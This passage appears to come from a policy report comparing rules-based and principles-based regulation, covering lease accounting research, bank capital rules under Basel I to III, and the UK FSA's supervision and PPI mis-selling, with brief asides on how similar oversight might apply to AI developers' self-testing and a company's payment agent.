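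A norm of this kind can work like a rule that nobody has properly examined. Around 2005, at least 274 companies had to correct their accounts because they had misapplied lease standards in a similar way. Boyle quotes a study that attributed the errors to a "de-facto GAAP" built on common industry practice (GAAP is the US set of accounting standards). If supervisors leave a principle unexplained for long enough, firms and their advisers may decide among themselves what it means.

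### What companies' accounts add

Published accounts contain companies' real decisions, whereas the experiments asked people about an invented lease. However, companies under different standards may also differ in other ways. *Financial Reporting Outcomes under Rules-Based and Principles-Based Accounting Standards* (Collins and colleagues, 2012) compared lease classifications from 2007 to 2009 at matched companies in the Fortune Global 500, a list of the world's largest companies. The table gives the figures for 2009, except for the last row, which covers the whole sample.

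| | American standard, with 75% and 90% tests | International standard, without them |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 32 | 32 |
| Average share of leases on the balance sheet | 9% | 14% |
| Median share | 3% | 10% |
| Companies with no leases on the balance sheet | 10 | 4 |

The two groups leased to about the same extent overall, so the gap doesn't simply reflect American companies leasing more. The international standard had one extra test, for assets so specialised that only the lessee could use them, but it probably applied to too few leases to explain the difference. Collins and colleagues also found little sign that companies' classifications varied more under the open wording, and some sign that they varied less. Still, most leases in both groups stayed off the balance sheet, so removing the numerical thresholds had only a limited effect. The 2019 reform later brought nearly all leases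 onto the balance sheet.

American accounting standards range from detailed rules for derivatives to fairly open wording for inventory, so American companies rely on principles to different degrees. Folsom, Hribar and colleagues (2016), in *Principles-Based Standards and Earnings Attributes*, measured that reliance for each company and year. Where companies' standards were more principles-based, their earnings were on average more informative, persisted longer and were more closely linked to future cash flows. But managers abused the extra discretion to manage earnings when the company was near bankruptcy, issuing shares, growing fast or close to a prominent profit target, which is when investors most need reliable figures. The comparison also can't fully separate the effect of the standards' wording from that of the company's business, since a company with many derivatives has both more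 rules to follow and earnings that are harder to measure.

Later studies have mostly found the same mixed results. Cho and Krishnan (2023), in *Principles-based accounting standards and audit outcomes*, associate principles-based standards with lower audit risk and lower audit fees, except at companies with incentives to manage earnings. *The impact of principles-based vs rules-based accounting standards on reporting quality* reports a lower probability of financial misconduct under principles-based standards but more earnings management through accruals, the entries that record income or costs before cash changes hands. By contrast, *Principles versus rules based standards* (2024) finds a significant improvement in accounting quality after ASC 606, which replaced detailed American rules on revenue with a more general model. However, ASC 606 applied to all listed companies from about the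 same time, so its effect is hard to separate from other changes at the time.

Open wording might also expose companies to more lawsuits. Detailed rules could protect a company that has followed them, or they could give investors a list of exact breaches to plead. Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler (2012), in *Rules-Based Accounting Standards and Litigation*, found that rules-based standards were associated with fewer class actions by investors, but not with how the cases ended. The sample included 353 class actions from 1996 to 2005, and the company had restated its earnings in 189 of them (Insurance Journal, 2013). The finding gives some support to companies that ask for detailed rules as protection. But if fear of being second-guessed also makes accountants cautious under open wording, as Agoglia and colleagues suggest, lawmakers can't remove all of that fear without losing some of the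 caution.

### One bond, several values

The lease studies give little support to the worry that open wording makes accounts impossible to compare, but banks' treatment of Greek government bonds in 2011 gives it more. When European banks published their half-year accounts that summer, Greece was seeking relief from its creditors and its bonds were trading at a steep discount. BNP Paribas wrote its Greek bonds down by 21% and the Royal Bank of Scotland by about half, although both applied the same international standard, IAS 39. On €1 billion of bonds, the difference is roughly €290 million of reported loss.

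Much of the difference depended on whether the bonds still had an active market. If they did, market prices determined the loss. A bank that considered the market inactive could instead estimate what Greece would eventually pay, and several banks wrote their bonds down by 21%, a figure taken from a debt exchange that a group of creditors had proposed in July. Hans Hoogervorst, chairman of the board that writes the international standards, objected in a letter to the European securities regulator in August. He wrote that trading had declined but transactions were still taking place, so banks should not have used their own models instead of market prices. By the third quarter BNP Paribas had raised its write-down to 60%.

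This is weaker evidence against principles than it may seem, because Hunter and colleagues name IAS 39 as one of the more rules-based international standards. Its detail did not prevent the divergence, because so much depended on one judgement about the market. The banks also had a strong incentive to report a small loss while investors were questioning their capital. The problem came to light because many banks held the same bonds and published their figures within weeks of each other. A supervisor who collects firms' answers to the same question before publication could catch such differences earlier, whether the standard is precise or open-ended.

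### Why redrafting doesn't end the contest

Standard-setters usually respond to avoidance by changing the wording, and companies then respond to the new wording. This is easy with financial products, because changing a bond's terms costs much less than rebuilding an office. Sunder, in *Paradox of Writing Clear Rules*, points out that accounting largely defines what a share, bond or derivative is, whereas an office building or a car exists however anyone accounts for it.

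Dye (2002), in *Classifications Manipulation and Nash Accounting Standards*, distinguished the official standard from the "shadow standard" that companies actually follow once they have adjusted their transactions. A simplified calculation with the 90% lease test illustrates the difference. Suppose that keeping a lease off the balance sheet is worth $20,000 to a company, and that each percentage point it cuts from the value of the payments costs $4,000 in fees and less convenient terms. The highest share from which a company will bother to get below the line is:

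Shadow line = official line + (gain ÷ cost per point) = 90% + (20,000 ÷ 4,000) = 95%

Companies now structure leases that would naturally have come to between 90% and 95% so that they fall just below 90%, and only those above 95% appear as debts. The standard-setter could lower the official line to 85%, which would bring the shadow line down to 90%. The leases it wanted to include would then appear as debts. But companies whose leases would naturally have come to between 85% and 90% would now spend money to get them under the new line, even though nobody meant to include those leases. Dye also examined when such pressure leads to "standards creep".

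In a later essay, *Financial engineering and arms race between accounting standard setters*, Dye, Glover and Sunder (2015) present a general theorem that no way of writing accounting standards can eliminate all of companies' financial engineering. They use the history of lease accounting to argue that standard-setters also respond more slowly than companies, and they discuss judging a standard partly by how much engineering it encourages. In the calculation above, that would mean counting the money companies spend on reshaping leases as well as the debts that appear.

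An open-ended standard can raise the cost of avoidance because a company doesn't know how much it must change a transaction to fall outside the standard. That advantage lasts only while the threshold is uncertain, and a trade body's guidance or an industry norm can create a new, clear threshold. Dye, Glover and Sunder also list influences that redrafting a standard doesn't change, including managers' pay, how much companies disclose about their financial engineering, and the difficulty of auditing complex transactions.

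### A middle course and the evidence it needs

In 2003, before most of these studies, the SEC's staff sent Congress a report on whether the United States should adopt principles-based accounting. The staff proposed "objectives-oriented" standards, which would state their accounting objective, contain few exceptions and no percentage tests, and include enough guidance for accountants to apply them consistently. They rejected detailed rules because these gave financial engineers a "roadmap" around the purpose of a standard, and "principles-only" standards because these gave accountants too little structure and regulators too little to enforce. They also rejected the international standards as a model because they considered some of them rules-based and others too general.

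The old standard on company mergers was an example of what the staff wanted to end. It set twelve conditions for pooling, a favourable treatment that let the buyer combine the two companies' books without recording the full price it had paid. The buyer had to acquire at least 90% of the other company through an exchange of stock, so one that acquired 89% could not qualify. The staff thought that accountants still had to use judgement under conditions like these, to decide which of many exceptions applied.

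The weak point of the proposal is the phrase "appropriate amount" of guidance. Everyone can agree with it because it doesn't specify how much detail is enough, and the staff acknowledged that nobody could test the idea directly before adopting it. The later lease standard illustrates the difficulty. Its guidance accepts 75% as a reading of "major part", but Hunter and colleagues' participants put the phrase at about 63% when given only the words. Publishing the 75% figure may well have removed some of the caution that the open wording had produced. A regulator that offers a numerical safe harbour beneath a principle runs the same risk.

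Chicago Booth's *A Guide for More Accurate, Transparent Financial Reporting* summarises a model by Pingyang Gao, Haresh Sapra and Hao Xue that gives a more usable criterion. Accountants and auditors should exercise judgement when the evidence about a transaction is good enough, but a rule works better when the evidence is weak, because managers can then exploit that judgement. This fits the experiments with auditors, since a principle restrains a company only if somebody is able and willing to dispute the company's answer. The criterion would also have favoured a firm rule for the Greek bonds once banks began to disagree about whether the bonds' prices were meaningful.

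The same criterion applies to the company with the payment agent. If an outsider can reconstruct from its logs why the agent made each payment, a supervisor can dispute a poor claim of effective control. If the supervisor has only the company's account, the £10,000 limit at least provides something to check. The experiments are a less certain guide to how the agent will behave. Open wording restrained accountants who expected to defend their decisions and who thought about what a lease really was, but none of these studies tested whether software responds the same way. Until someone tests this, a company that relies on open wording needs an employee who knows what the agent is doing and expects to answer for it.

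## Bank capital: fixed weights, banks' own models and minimum floors

Capital requirements set how much a bank must be able to lose before the people who lent to it lose money. A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders have invested plus the profits it has kept. If a bank funds a $100 loan with $8 of capital and $92 of deposits, it can lose $8 on the loan and still repay its depositors. Banks often prefer to hold less capital than society would want, partly because deposit insurance and government rescues shift some of the cost of failure to others.

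The Basel Committee, a group of national bank supervisors, writes the international agreements on how much capital banks need. Its first agreement used fixed numbers, its second relied heavily on banks' own estimates of risk, and its third kept those estimates but set minimums for them.

### Basel I and the cheap guarantee

Basel I (1988) sorted a bank's assets into a few groups and gave each a weight between 0% and 100%. Loans to companies had a weight of 100%, and capital had to be at least 8% of the weighted total:

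Capital = amount × weight × 8% = $100 × 100% × 8% = $8

Haldane and Madouros (2012), in the Bank of England speech *The dog and the frisbee*, point out that Basel I was only 30 pages long and that a bank could do the calculation with pen and paper. But it put a sound manufacturer and a struggling one in the same group, and the struggling one paid more interest, so a bank could earn more by making riskier loans without adding capital. Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence on Basel I for the Basel Committee, distinguish this shift to riskier loans within a group from "capital arbitrage", in which a bank rearranges its assets so that they need less capital.

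The largest example of capital arbitrage became the conduit, a special purpose entity, like those Enron used, that a bank set up to buy loans and securities. According to *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013), conduits typically bought assets that lasted three to five years and paid for them with commercial paper, short-term debt that usually fell due within 30 days. Conduits had to keep selling new paper to repay the old, so investors wanted a bank to back it.

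The capital requirement depended on how the bank worded its promise. Under a credit guarantee, the bank repaid investors whatever happened to the conduit's assets, and regulators treated this like a loan on the bank's balance sheet. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank repaid investors only if the assets weren't already in default. Regulators treated this as a short-term credit line to cover a cash shortage, and Basel I required no capital for a line of up to one year.

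| Where the $100 corporate loan sits | Capital needed |
|---|---|
| On the bank's balance sheet | $8.00 |
| In a conduit with a credit guarantee | $8.00 |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, under Basel I | none |
| The same conduit, in the United States from 2004 | $0.80 |
| The same conduit, under Basel II's standard approach | $1.60 |

In practice the two guarantees covered nearly the same losses. Banks defined default by slow-moving measures, such as a credit rating falling below a certain grade. Investors who saw trouble coming could let their paper mature and collect from the bank before the assets officially defaulted. Defining default this way was creative compliance with a reasonable distinction between running short of cash and losing money.

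After Enron's collapse, a new accounting interpretation, FIN 46, replaced the 3% test and would have made American banks bring many conduits onto their balance sheets. But in July 2004 the bank regulators let banks leave conduit assets out of their weighted totals and set the charge for liquidity guarantees at a tenth of the normal requirement. American banks also had to meet a separate limit based on total assets. They kept a conduit out of that total by selling outsiders a note that absorbed the conduit's expected losses, which were tiny because past defaults had been rare. Acharya and colleagues cite an estimate that these notes came to 0.1% of conduit assets, or $100,000 for a conduit with $100 million, compared with $3 million under the old test.

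The amount of conduit paper outstanding barely grew between late 2001 and late 2004, while its capital treatment was uncertain, but it reached $1.3 trillion by July 2007. At the start of 2007, Citigroup's conduits had $92.7 billion outstanding, slightly more than the bank's core capital, and ABN Amro's had more than twice that bank's core capital outstanding.

In August 2007 BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities, and investors began refusing to buy new conduit paper. Acharya and colleagues found that the banks bore most of the losses. Investors with liquidity guarantees got everything back, and only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008. If the conduits' assets lost 5% to 15% of their value, the banks lost $68 billion to $204 billion, and they had held almost no capital against these losses.

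Banks' use of conduits supports the view that saving capital was an important motive. Among 126 large American and European banks, those with less equity relative to total assets had more conduit paper with liquidity guarantees. Acharya and colleagues found no such relationship for credit guarantees, which offered almost the same protection but saved no capital. Spain and Portugal required full capital for conduits, and their banks didn't sponsor any. Evidence from two countries isn't proof, but it suggests that the 8% requirement could have worked if regulators had applied it to everything banks had promised to pay for.

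### Basel II and the banks' own estimates

Regulators responded to Basel I's bluntness by relying more on banks' own risk estimates and examining how banks managed risk, rather than by adding more groups and weights. According to Ward (2002), in *The Supervisory Approach*, they did so because rules are hard to write for a complicated world and go out of date as it changes. Ward criticised this approach two years before the Basel Committee agreed Basel II.

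Under Basel II, a bank could keep using fixed weights, known as the standard approach, or ask to use its own models. A bank using its own models estimated how likely each borrower was to default within a year, and a formula written by the Committee converted that estimate into a weight. In the advanced version, the bank also estimated other quantities, such as how much it would lose after a default. The agreement combined an open-ended duty to make reasonably accurate estimates with a very detailed formula for using them.

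Supervisors had real powers over the models. In Germany, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and the supervisor had to approve the model before the bank could use it to calculate its capital requirement. The bank then had to check the model against actual defaults every year. It also had to move whole portfolios to the new approach, so it couldn't move only the loans with favorable estimates.

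Behn, Haselmann and Vig (*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, 2021) tested how well this worked between 2008 and 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in their data applied to use models, but those 45 made about half of the loans. Approval came one portfolio at a time, so the same bank had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others still waiting for approval. The banks reported default estimates for both kinds.

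This allowed an unusually good comparison. Suppose a manufacturer borrows from two banks, and both estimate the chance that it will default within a year. One bank has an approved model for that portfolio, so a lower estimate reduces the capital it needs, while the other is still waiting for approval and gains nothing immediately. Across such cases, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't, for the same firm in the same year. Correcting the median estimate for this gap would have raised the capital required for each €100 of unsecured loan from €5.19 to between €5.85 and €6.09.

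The estimates were also too low in absolute terms, averaging 1.8% for loans under approved models while actual defaults ran between 2.1% and 3.0% a year. An unexpected recession probably doesn't explain the gap, because the banks' estimates for loans awaiting approval closely matched defaults in 2008 and were slightly too high in later years.

The error was largest for the loans that looked safest. Behn and colleagues divided the loans under approved models into four equal groups by reported risk:

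| Reported chance of default within a year | Actual defaults compared with reported risk | Capital per €100, using reported risk | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Under the Committee's formula, required capital rises steeply at low levels of risk, so a small reduction in a low estimate reduces the requirement a lot. Replacing the reported estimates with actual default rates would have increased the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The safest-looking group accounted for €24.4 billion of that. The total is approximate, but rounding or a few bad loans can't explain an error this large.

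It's harder to establish whether the banks knew their reported risk estimates were too low. They charged an average of 8.8% interest on loans covered by approved models and 7.9% on other loans, which suggests that their lending staff saw risks missing from the estimates. However, the researchers had to infer interest rates and could do so for only a small part of the sample. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower risks for the same firm than banks with more.

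Banks didn't cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new approach. Supervisors would probably have noticed such a cut. The underestimation was worse for loans made after the reform. Loan officers may have stopped recording unfavourable impressions that were hard to verify, such as doubts about a firm's managers. A more innocent explanation is that when several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the most optimistic model may offer the best terms and win the loan, so each bank collects borrowers whose risk its own model underestimates. Behn and colleagues think the interest rates suggest that banks knew their estimates were too low, but they don't allege fraud. Which explanation is right makes little difference to a bank's ability to absorb losses.

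The approved models were slightly better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't. But a model can rank borrowers well and still underestimate the risk of every one of them, and a supervisor who tests mainly the ranking will miss this. German supervisors were also examining hundreds of models one at a time, often with too few defaults in each to prove a bias, and they couldn't see the interest rates. Giving banks more freedom seems to have made the problem worse. Under the advanced version, where banks estimated more of the inputs, risk weights tended to be lower even though losses were higher.

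### AI developers as their own examiners

In *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, Paech, a professor of financial law, argues that AI regulators have the same disadvantage as bank supervisors before 2008, because the firms they oversee know far more than they do. A lawmaker might try to use that knowledge by letting each AI developer test its own system and apply safeguards in proportion to the results. As under Basel II, the firm's own measurements would then determine how many safeguards it has to pay for.

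The German evidence suggests that such measurements could become too favourable without anyone falsifying a result. A developer can choose which tests to run, how hard to look for failures and when to stop looking. German supervisors had approved the banks' models, so a regulator that approved the testing method in advance might still receive biased results.

The comparison is weak in several places. A lower default estimate saved a bank an amount of money set by a formula, whereas a developer may benefit less directly from a good test result. Defaults are also common and easy to count, so Behn and colleagues could check 237,985 loan records against what happened. Serious failures by agents may be rare or go unrecorded, and developers may define them differently. A biased safety test could therefore stay in use longer than a biased credit model.

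AI is easier to check in another respect, because an outside examiner with access to an agent can repeat the developer's test or run a new one, whereas nobody can make the same loan again under the same conditions. In a rough banking equivalent, the Financial Services Authority asked British banks in 2009 how much capital they would hold against the same hypothetical portfolio, and Haldane and Madouros wanted supervisors to repeat the exercise internationally. The German study gives regulators good reason to arrange common tests of this kind for agents, but its figures of 22% to 29% can't be used to estimate how far off developers' own results are likely to be.

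### Basel III and two minimums

Basel III kept the models but limited how much they could reduce a bank's required capital. The leverage ratio, part of the 2010 agreement, ignores risk weights. A bank's capital must be at least 3% of its total exposure, so its exposure can't be more than about 33 times its capital, however low its models rate the risk. Some countries already judged banks by a simple ratio of equity to assets before 1988, according to the Bank of England's *constraining discretion in bank regulation*.

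The output floor, which the Committee agreed in 2017, compares the models with the standard approach. A bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets both ways and can't use a figure below 72.5% of the standard one:

Weighted assets = the larger of (models' total) and (72.5% × standard total)

The two minimums restrict different things. The leverage ratio depends on the bank's size and doesn't change when its assets get riskier. The floor does take account of risk, but through weights that regulators have fixed. The German figures can show how both would work on loans with a standard weight of 100%. One bank in the table below holds only the safest-looking loans, and the other holds equal amounts from all four groups. (The calculation treats all capital as the same, although the leverage ratio accepts fewer kinds than the 8% requirement.)

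| Capital per €100 of loans | Bank with the safest-looking loans | Bank with an equal mix |
|---|---|---|
| From the bank's models | €1.90 | €6.50 |
| From the 3% leverage ratio | €3.00 | €3.00 |
| From the output floor (72.5% × €8) | €5.80 | €5.80 |
| What the bank must hold | €5.80 | €6.50 |
| What actual defaults would have required | €6.10 | €9.40 |

The output floor removes nearly all of the shortfall at the bank with the safest-looking loans. Neither minimum affects the bank with the mixture, because its models already give a higher figure, so it remains €2.90 short. A minimum limits how wrong a model can be in the bank's favour, but it doesn't correct errors when the model's figure is already above the minimum, so supervisors still have to examine the models.

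Countries have been slow to apply the floor. The EU began to apply its version in January 2025, and it is due to rise in steps from 50% to 72.5% by 2030. In the same month, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority postponed its version until January 2027. The United States already had a stricter limit, since a 2010 law stopped banks from using models to go below the requirement under the simpler standard approach.

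American regulators have changed direction on the rest of the agreement. In March 2026 they issued three proposals to replace a disputed one from 2023, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reported that the new version had no deadline, which made it hard for banks' risk teams to get money for the work. The new version would cut capital requirements by about 5%, whereas the earlier one might have raised them by 20%, according to a Chinese news report (中财网, *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利*, 2026). At the start of December the Federal Reserve was preparing to finish the rules and hoped to do so by the end of the year, according to a report on testimony by its vice chair for supervision (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*,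 2026). Even a minimum that is simple to state can take many years to negotiate, because every percentage point costs somebody money.

### Whether simple measures work better

Haldane and Madouros wanted to go further than Basel III and remove banks' models from the requirements. Basel II was 347 pages long and Basel III was 616, and a large bank's models could contain thousands of estimated parameters for its loans and perhaps millions once its trading was included. Banks estimated these from 20 or 30 years of lending data at best, which might include a single crisis. A complex model fitted to so little data can fit chance patterns that don't last, and so predict worse than a simpler model.

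They compared two measures from before the 2008 crisis at about 100 banks with more than $100 billion in assets, 37 of which later failed or needed government help. The risk-weighted capital ratio didn't differ significantly between those 37 banks and the rest, but the plain leverage ratio was significantly lower at the 37, by an average of 1.2 percentage points.

The result reversed in a sample of about 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio didn't do so reliably. Haldane and Madouros suggest that small banks may have simpler risks, which are easier to weigh correctly. Alternatively, American banks already had to meet a leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets that only the risk-weighted ratio would reflect.

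To choose between these explanations, they predicted failures among the American banks from random samples of different sizes. With a sample of 100 banks, a model with five kinds of indicator did worse than any single indicator, and worse than assuming that every bank had the same chance of failing. With 1,000 banks, it did better than that assumption but still worse than a single measure of how much cash and easily sold assets a bank held. This supports their warning about fitting complicated models to little data, but it doesn't rule out the other explanation, because the test didn't examine how banks behave once a regulator enforces the simple measure.

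Acharya and colleagues used the leverage ratio to identify banks short of capital because banks weren't managing that ratio to satisfy regulators. That may also be why the ratio worked well among the large international banks. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that predicts well tends to stop doing so once people have a reason to manage it.

The incentive is easy to calculate. If a bank must meet both an 8% requirement on weighted assets and a 3% leverage ratio, the two are equal when the average weight is 37.5%:

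8% × 37.5% = 3%

Until its average risk weight reaches 37.5%, the leverage ratio decides how much capital the bank needs, so the bank can exchange government bonds for riskier loans without adding capital. If the leverage ratio were the only rule, the bank could keep doing this beyond 37.5%. The BSA's *leverage ratio review interim report*, a response from the trade body for British building societies, similarly warns that a uniform ratio could push the societies, which mostly make low-risk home loans, into riskier businesses than they would naturally choose. A trade body has an interest in lower requirements, but Basel I had already given banks the same incentive to take more risk within each of its groups.

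Haldane and Madouros accept this objection and recommend giving the risk-weighted capital and leverage requirements equal standing, so that a bank that takes more risk to exploit one is constrained by the other. Their figures also suggest that the level of a minimum matters as much as its simplicity. They estimate that protecting the largest banks in the crisis would have required a leverage ratio above 7%. The ratio that best balanced missed failures against false alarms was about 4%, so a 3% minimum would have been simple but too low.

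### What a crude minimum adds

The banking record supports using a crude minimum and a flexible test together. The flexible test can account for differences that a fixed number misses, and the minimum still works when the firm's estimates are wrong or self-serving. The minimum has to depend on something the firm doesn't estimate, such as the total amount lent, the number of payments an agent makes or the computing power used to train a model. It also has to cover activities the firm has moved elsewhere but would still have to pay for. For example, a 3% leverage ratio that left out guarantees to conduits would have missed Citigroup's $92.7 billion exposure to them.

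A supervisor could similarly let the company with the payment agent use its own tests to decide how many payments a person reviews. Suppose those tests show one wrong payment in 10,000. An agent that makes 2,000 payments a day would then make about one mistake a week. If the tests were as inaccurate as the estimates for Germany's safest-looking loans, the agent would make nearly two mistakes a day.

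The supervisor could add a minimum, such as requiring a person to check 100 randomly chosen payments every day whatever the tests show. Over 65 working days, reviewers would check 6,500 payments. They would expect to find fewer than one mistake if the company's estimate were right, and about six if the true rate were nine times higher. In the second case, they would catch only a few of the bad payments, and only if they actually checked each payment in the sample, but within three months the supervisor would have evidence that the company's tests were wrong. Germany's bank supervisors had no such sample, and the underestimates continued in every year of the study.

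## British supervision by principles before and after 2008

Under the Basel agreements, supervisors were expected to judge whether a bank's models were good enough. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated British finance from 2001 to 2013, relied on similar judgement in supervising much of what financial firms did. Its record includes a bank failure and an insurance scandal for which firms have paid £38.3 billion in compensation. Its successor has since rewritten the most important of its principles.

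### Eleven Principles and the rules beneath them

Most of the FSA's eleven Principles for Businesses were one sentence long. They covered integrity; skill, care and diligence; management and control; financial prudence; market conduct; customers' interests; communications with clients; conflicts of interest; relationships of trust with customers; clients' assets; and relations with regulators. Principle 6, for instance, required a firm to "pay due regard to the interests of its customers and treat them fairly".

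Black sets out three reasons the FSA gave for relying on principles, besides expecting them to outlast detailed rules. Detailed rules had failed to prevent misconduct such as the mis-selling of financial products to the public. Senior managers and small firms would find principles easier to use. Firms would also pay more attention to the purpose of a requirement and less to its letter. Politicians also favoured principles because London was competing with New York for financial business and flexible regulation helped to attract it.

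The FSA kept most of its detailed rules. It cut its money laundering rules to two pages, but Black considers this an easy cut because the old rules mainly repeated legislation and industry guidance. It also rewrote its rules on how firms deal with customers and, according to Investment Executive, expected the new version to be about half as long. European law limited how much more the FSA could remove from its Handbook, which ran to several thousand pages.

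A firm that broke a Principle could face a fine or public censure, but its customers could not sue over the breach. Ouseley (2011), in *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority*, accepted the FSA's explanation that it wanted to control how the Principles developed, and that private lawsuits would have passed that job to the courts. In Kaplow's terms, the FSA had written a standard and also wanted to be its main adjudicator.

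### Deference to banks, intrusion in retail markets

The FSA supervised large banks very differently from retail sales. At the banks, its supervisors checked that reporting lines, procedures and systems were in place, and left business strategy to the managers. Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chair in 2008, told a parliamentary committee that this approach reflected a belief that markets corrected themselves. He also said that politicians had pressed the FSA to be less intrusive and had not asked whether it was looking closely enough at banks' business models. Turner arrived after most of the failures, so he had little reason to defend the old approach.

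Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that depended heavily on borrowing from financial markets, lost access to that funding in the summer of 2007. The Bank of England had to give it an emergency loan in September, and the government later nationalised it. The FSA was supposed to monitor the bank on a "close and continuous" basis. Black describes the actual monitoring as remote and ad hoc, while the rest of the FSA assumed that much more monitoring was taking place. About eighteen months before the rescue, an FSA panel had put Northern Rock under its lightest regime and lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*.

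The FSA's internal auditors found that supervisors had paid too little attention to Northern Rock's business model as markets worsened. *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* reports that managers had not checked the supervisors' work properly and that key meetings had gone unrecorded. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, acknowledged that the supervision had fallen below an acceptable standard. Langton (2008), in *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*, quotes him as saying that nobody could tell whether better supervision would have changed the outcome.

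None of these findings suggests that Northern Rock exploited vague wording. Someone would also have had to check compliance with a detailed rule, and the FSA was hardly checking. When the FSA published the audit, its board confirmed its support for "more principles-based regulation", according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*. The board was defending its own policy, but the audit gave it some grounds to do so.

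In retail markets, the FSA built a programme called "treating customers fairly" on Principle 6. It required firms to deliver six outcomes and to produce internal data showing that they were doing so. Firms also had to send mystery shoppers to test their own sales staff. The programme covered every stage from designing a product to dealing with customers after the sale, including how firms paid commission.

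The FSA and the firms soon disagreed about what counted as evidence. Firms wanted to use customer satisfaction surveys to show that they had sold suitable products. The FSA replied that financial products are hard to understand, so a customer may be happy with an unsuitable one. A company with a payment agent could make the same mistake if it took a lack of supplier complaints as proof that its controls worked, because a supplier that the agent has paid twice may not complain.

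Black suggests two reasons why the FSA could be so much more intrusive with retail firms. Britain had a long history of mis-selling, and the victims were voters. These firms, unlike large banks, could not easily move their business to another country.

The FSA was also becoming more willing to punish firms for breaking a Principle alone, which its first leaders had assured firms it would not do. Cases based solely on Principles made up 30% of its enforcement actions in 2006/07 and 44% in 2007/08. These percentages don't show how many firms the FSA punished or how serious the cases were. Neither this tougher enforcement nor the methods used in retail markets spread to the supervision of banks' financial soundness. Black argues that the FSA's problem may have been that it was "not principles based enough".

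### More staff, interviews and larger fines

After the crisis the FSA began to call itself "outcomes-focused". Sants said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles" and that operating on principles alone was "illusory", according to Professional Adviser's *FSA admits weakness of 'principles-based' regulation*. The FSA left the Principles unchanged and mainly changed what its supervisors did.

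The FSA increased its supervisory staff by 30%. It had devoted roughly 60% of its resources to the conduct of business and 40% to the financial soundness of firms, and it reversed those proportions. Supervisors of the largest firms now needed the FSA's risk division to approve their plans. The division also assessed how much each person contributed at planning meetings.

The regulator also stopped relying on firms to choose competent senior people. Its approval process had looked mainly for signs of dishonesty, including minor criminal convictions such as driving offences, and had paid little attention to competence. Between October 2008 and January 2010, it rejected 25 of the 332 candidates it interviewed for influential positions. Black mentions anecdotal evidence that the regulator discouraged others before they reached an interview.

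The FSA first fined the chief executive of a listed company in May 2008, after he and the company, the furniture retailer Land of Leather, had let untrained staff sell payment protection insurance. He paid £14,000 and the company paid £210,000. Fines rose by 53% in 2009/10. Under a framework that the FSA announced in March 2010, a fine could reach 20% of a firm's revenue from the product or business area involved in the breach. For individuals, the limit in most cases was 40% of their pay from the job concerned.

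### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covers loan repayments if the borrower cannot make them, for example because of illness or unemployment. Banks often sold it with the loan, and many policies had a single premium that the bank added to the debt. Suppose a customer borrows £10,000 for five years and the bank adds a premium of £2,000. If the customer replaces the loan after one year, a proportionate refund for the four unused years would be £1,600. A common type of policy refunded less, and the customer would also have paid interest on the premium.

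When the FSA took over the regulation of insurance sales in January 2005, it wrote detailed rules for them. In a face-to-face sale, the seller had to hand over a written summary of the policy and say that it was important to read it. The rules did not specifically cover what else the seller said. The FSA gave the court several examples of conduct that its specific rules might miss:

| Conduct | Specific insurance rules | The FSA's reading of the Principles |
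|---|---|---|
| Selling a policy to someone who the seller knows can never claim | No specific ban | A breach, including of integrity and fair treatment |
| Selling, without advice, a policy that costs more than it could ever pay out | No specific ban | Integrity and fair treatment at issue |
| Selling, without advice, a policy with a poor refund to someone likely to refinance soon | No specific ban | A breach |
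| Describing a policy's benefits aloud but not its drawbacks | A written summary and a reminder to read it | An unfair presentation |

Complaints about PPI grew quickly. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between financial firms and their customers, upheld 89% of those it received in the year to March 2009. Its chairman had written to the FSA in July 2008 that the people complaining were a tiny fraction of those who would be entitled to compensation, and that leaving customers to complain individually was the wrong way to deal with the problem.

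The FSA published its measures in August 2010, listing common failings in PPI sales and linking them to the Principles and to specific rules. Under the measures, if a sale had been substantially flawed, the firm should assume that the customer would not have bought the policy, unless there was evidence to the contrary. The British Bankers' Association (BBA), the banks' trade body, asked the High Court to declare the measures unlawful.

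One of the BBA's two main arguments about the Principles was that firms could not owe customers compensation for breaching a Principle, because customers could not sue over the breach. Ouseley rejected this because the law had removed only the right to sue. The ombudsman still had to decide what was "fair and reasonable", and Ouseley thought an ombudsman who ignored the Principles would be failing in that duty.

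The BBA also argued that once the FSA had written specific rules for a type of sale, it could not use the Principles to add to them. Ouseley disagreed. In his view, the Principles applied at all times, and the specific rules only worked out what the Principles meant in particular situations. A firm could therefore follow every specific rule and still owe compensation under a Principle. The FSA accepted that it could not use a Principle to contradict a rule, but a duty to give a balanced sales talk did not require anything the rules prohibited.

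The ruling established that firms could owe compensation in this way, but not how often they did. The ombudsman service told the court that it knew of no case in which a firm had followed the specific rules and lost on the Principles alone. Ouseley could not confirm this from the decisions he saw, because they did not clearly separate the rules from the Principles. One of the specific rules repeated much of Principle 7, on clear communication, so many bad sales probably broke both.

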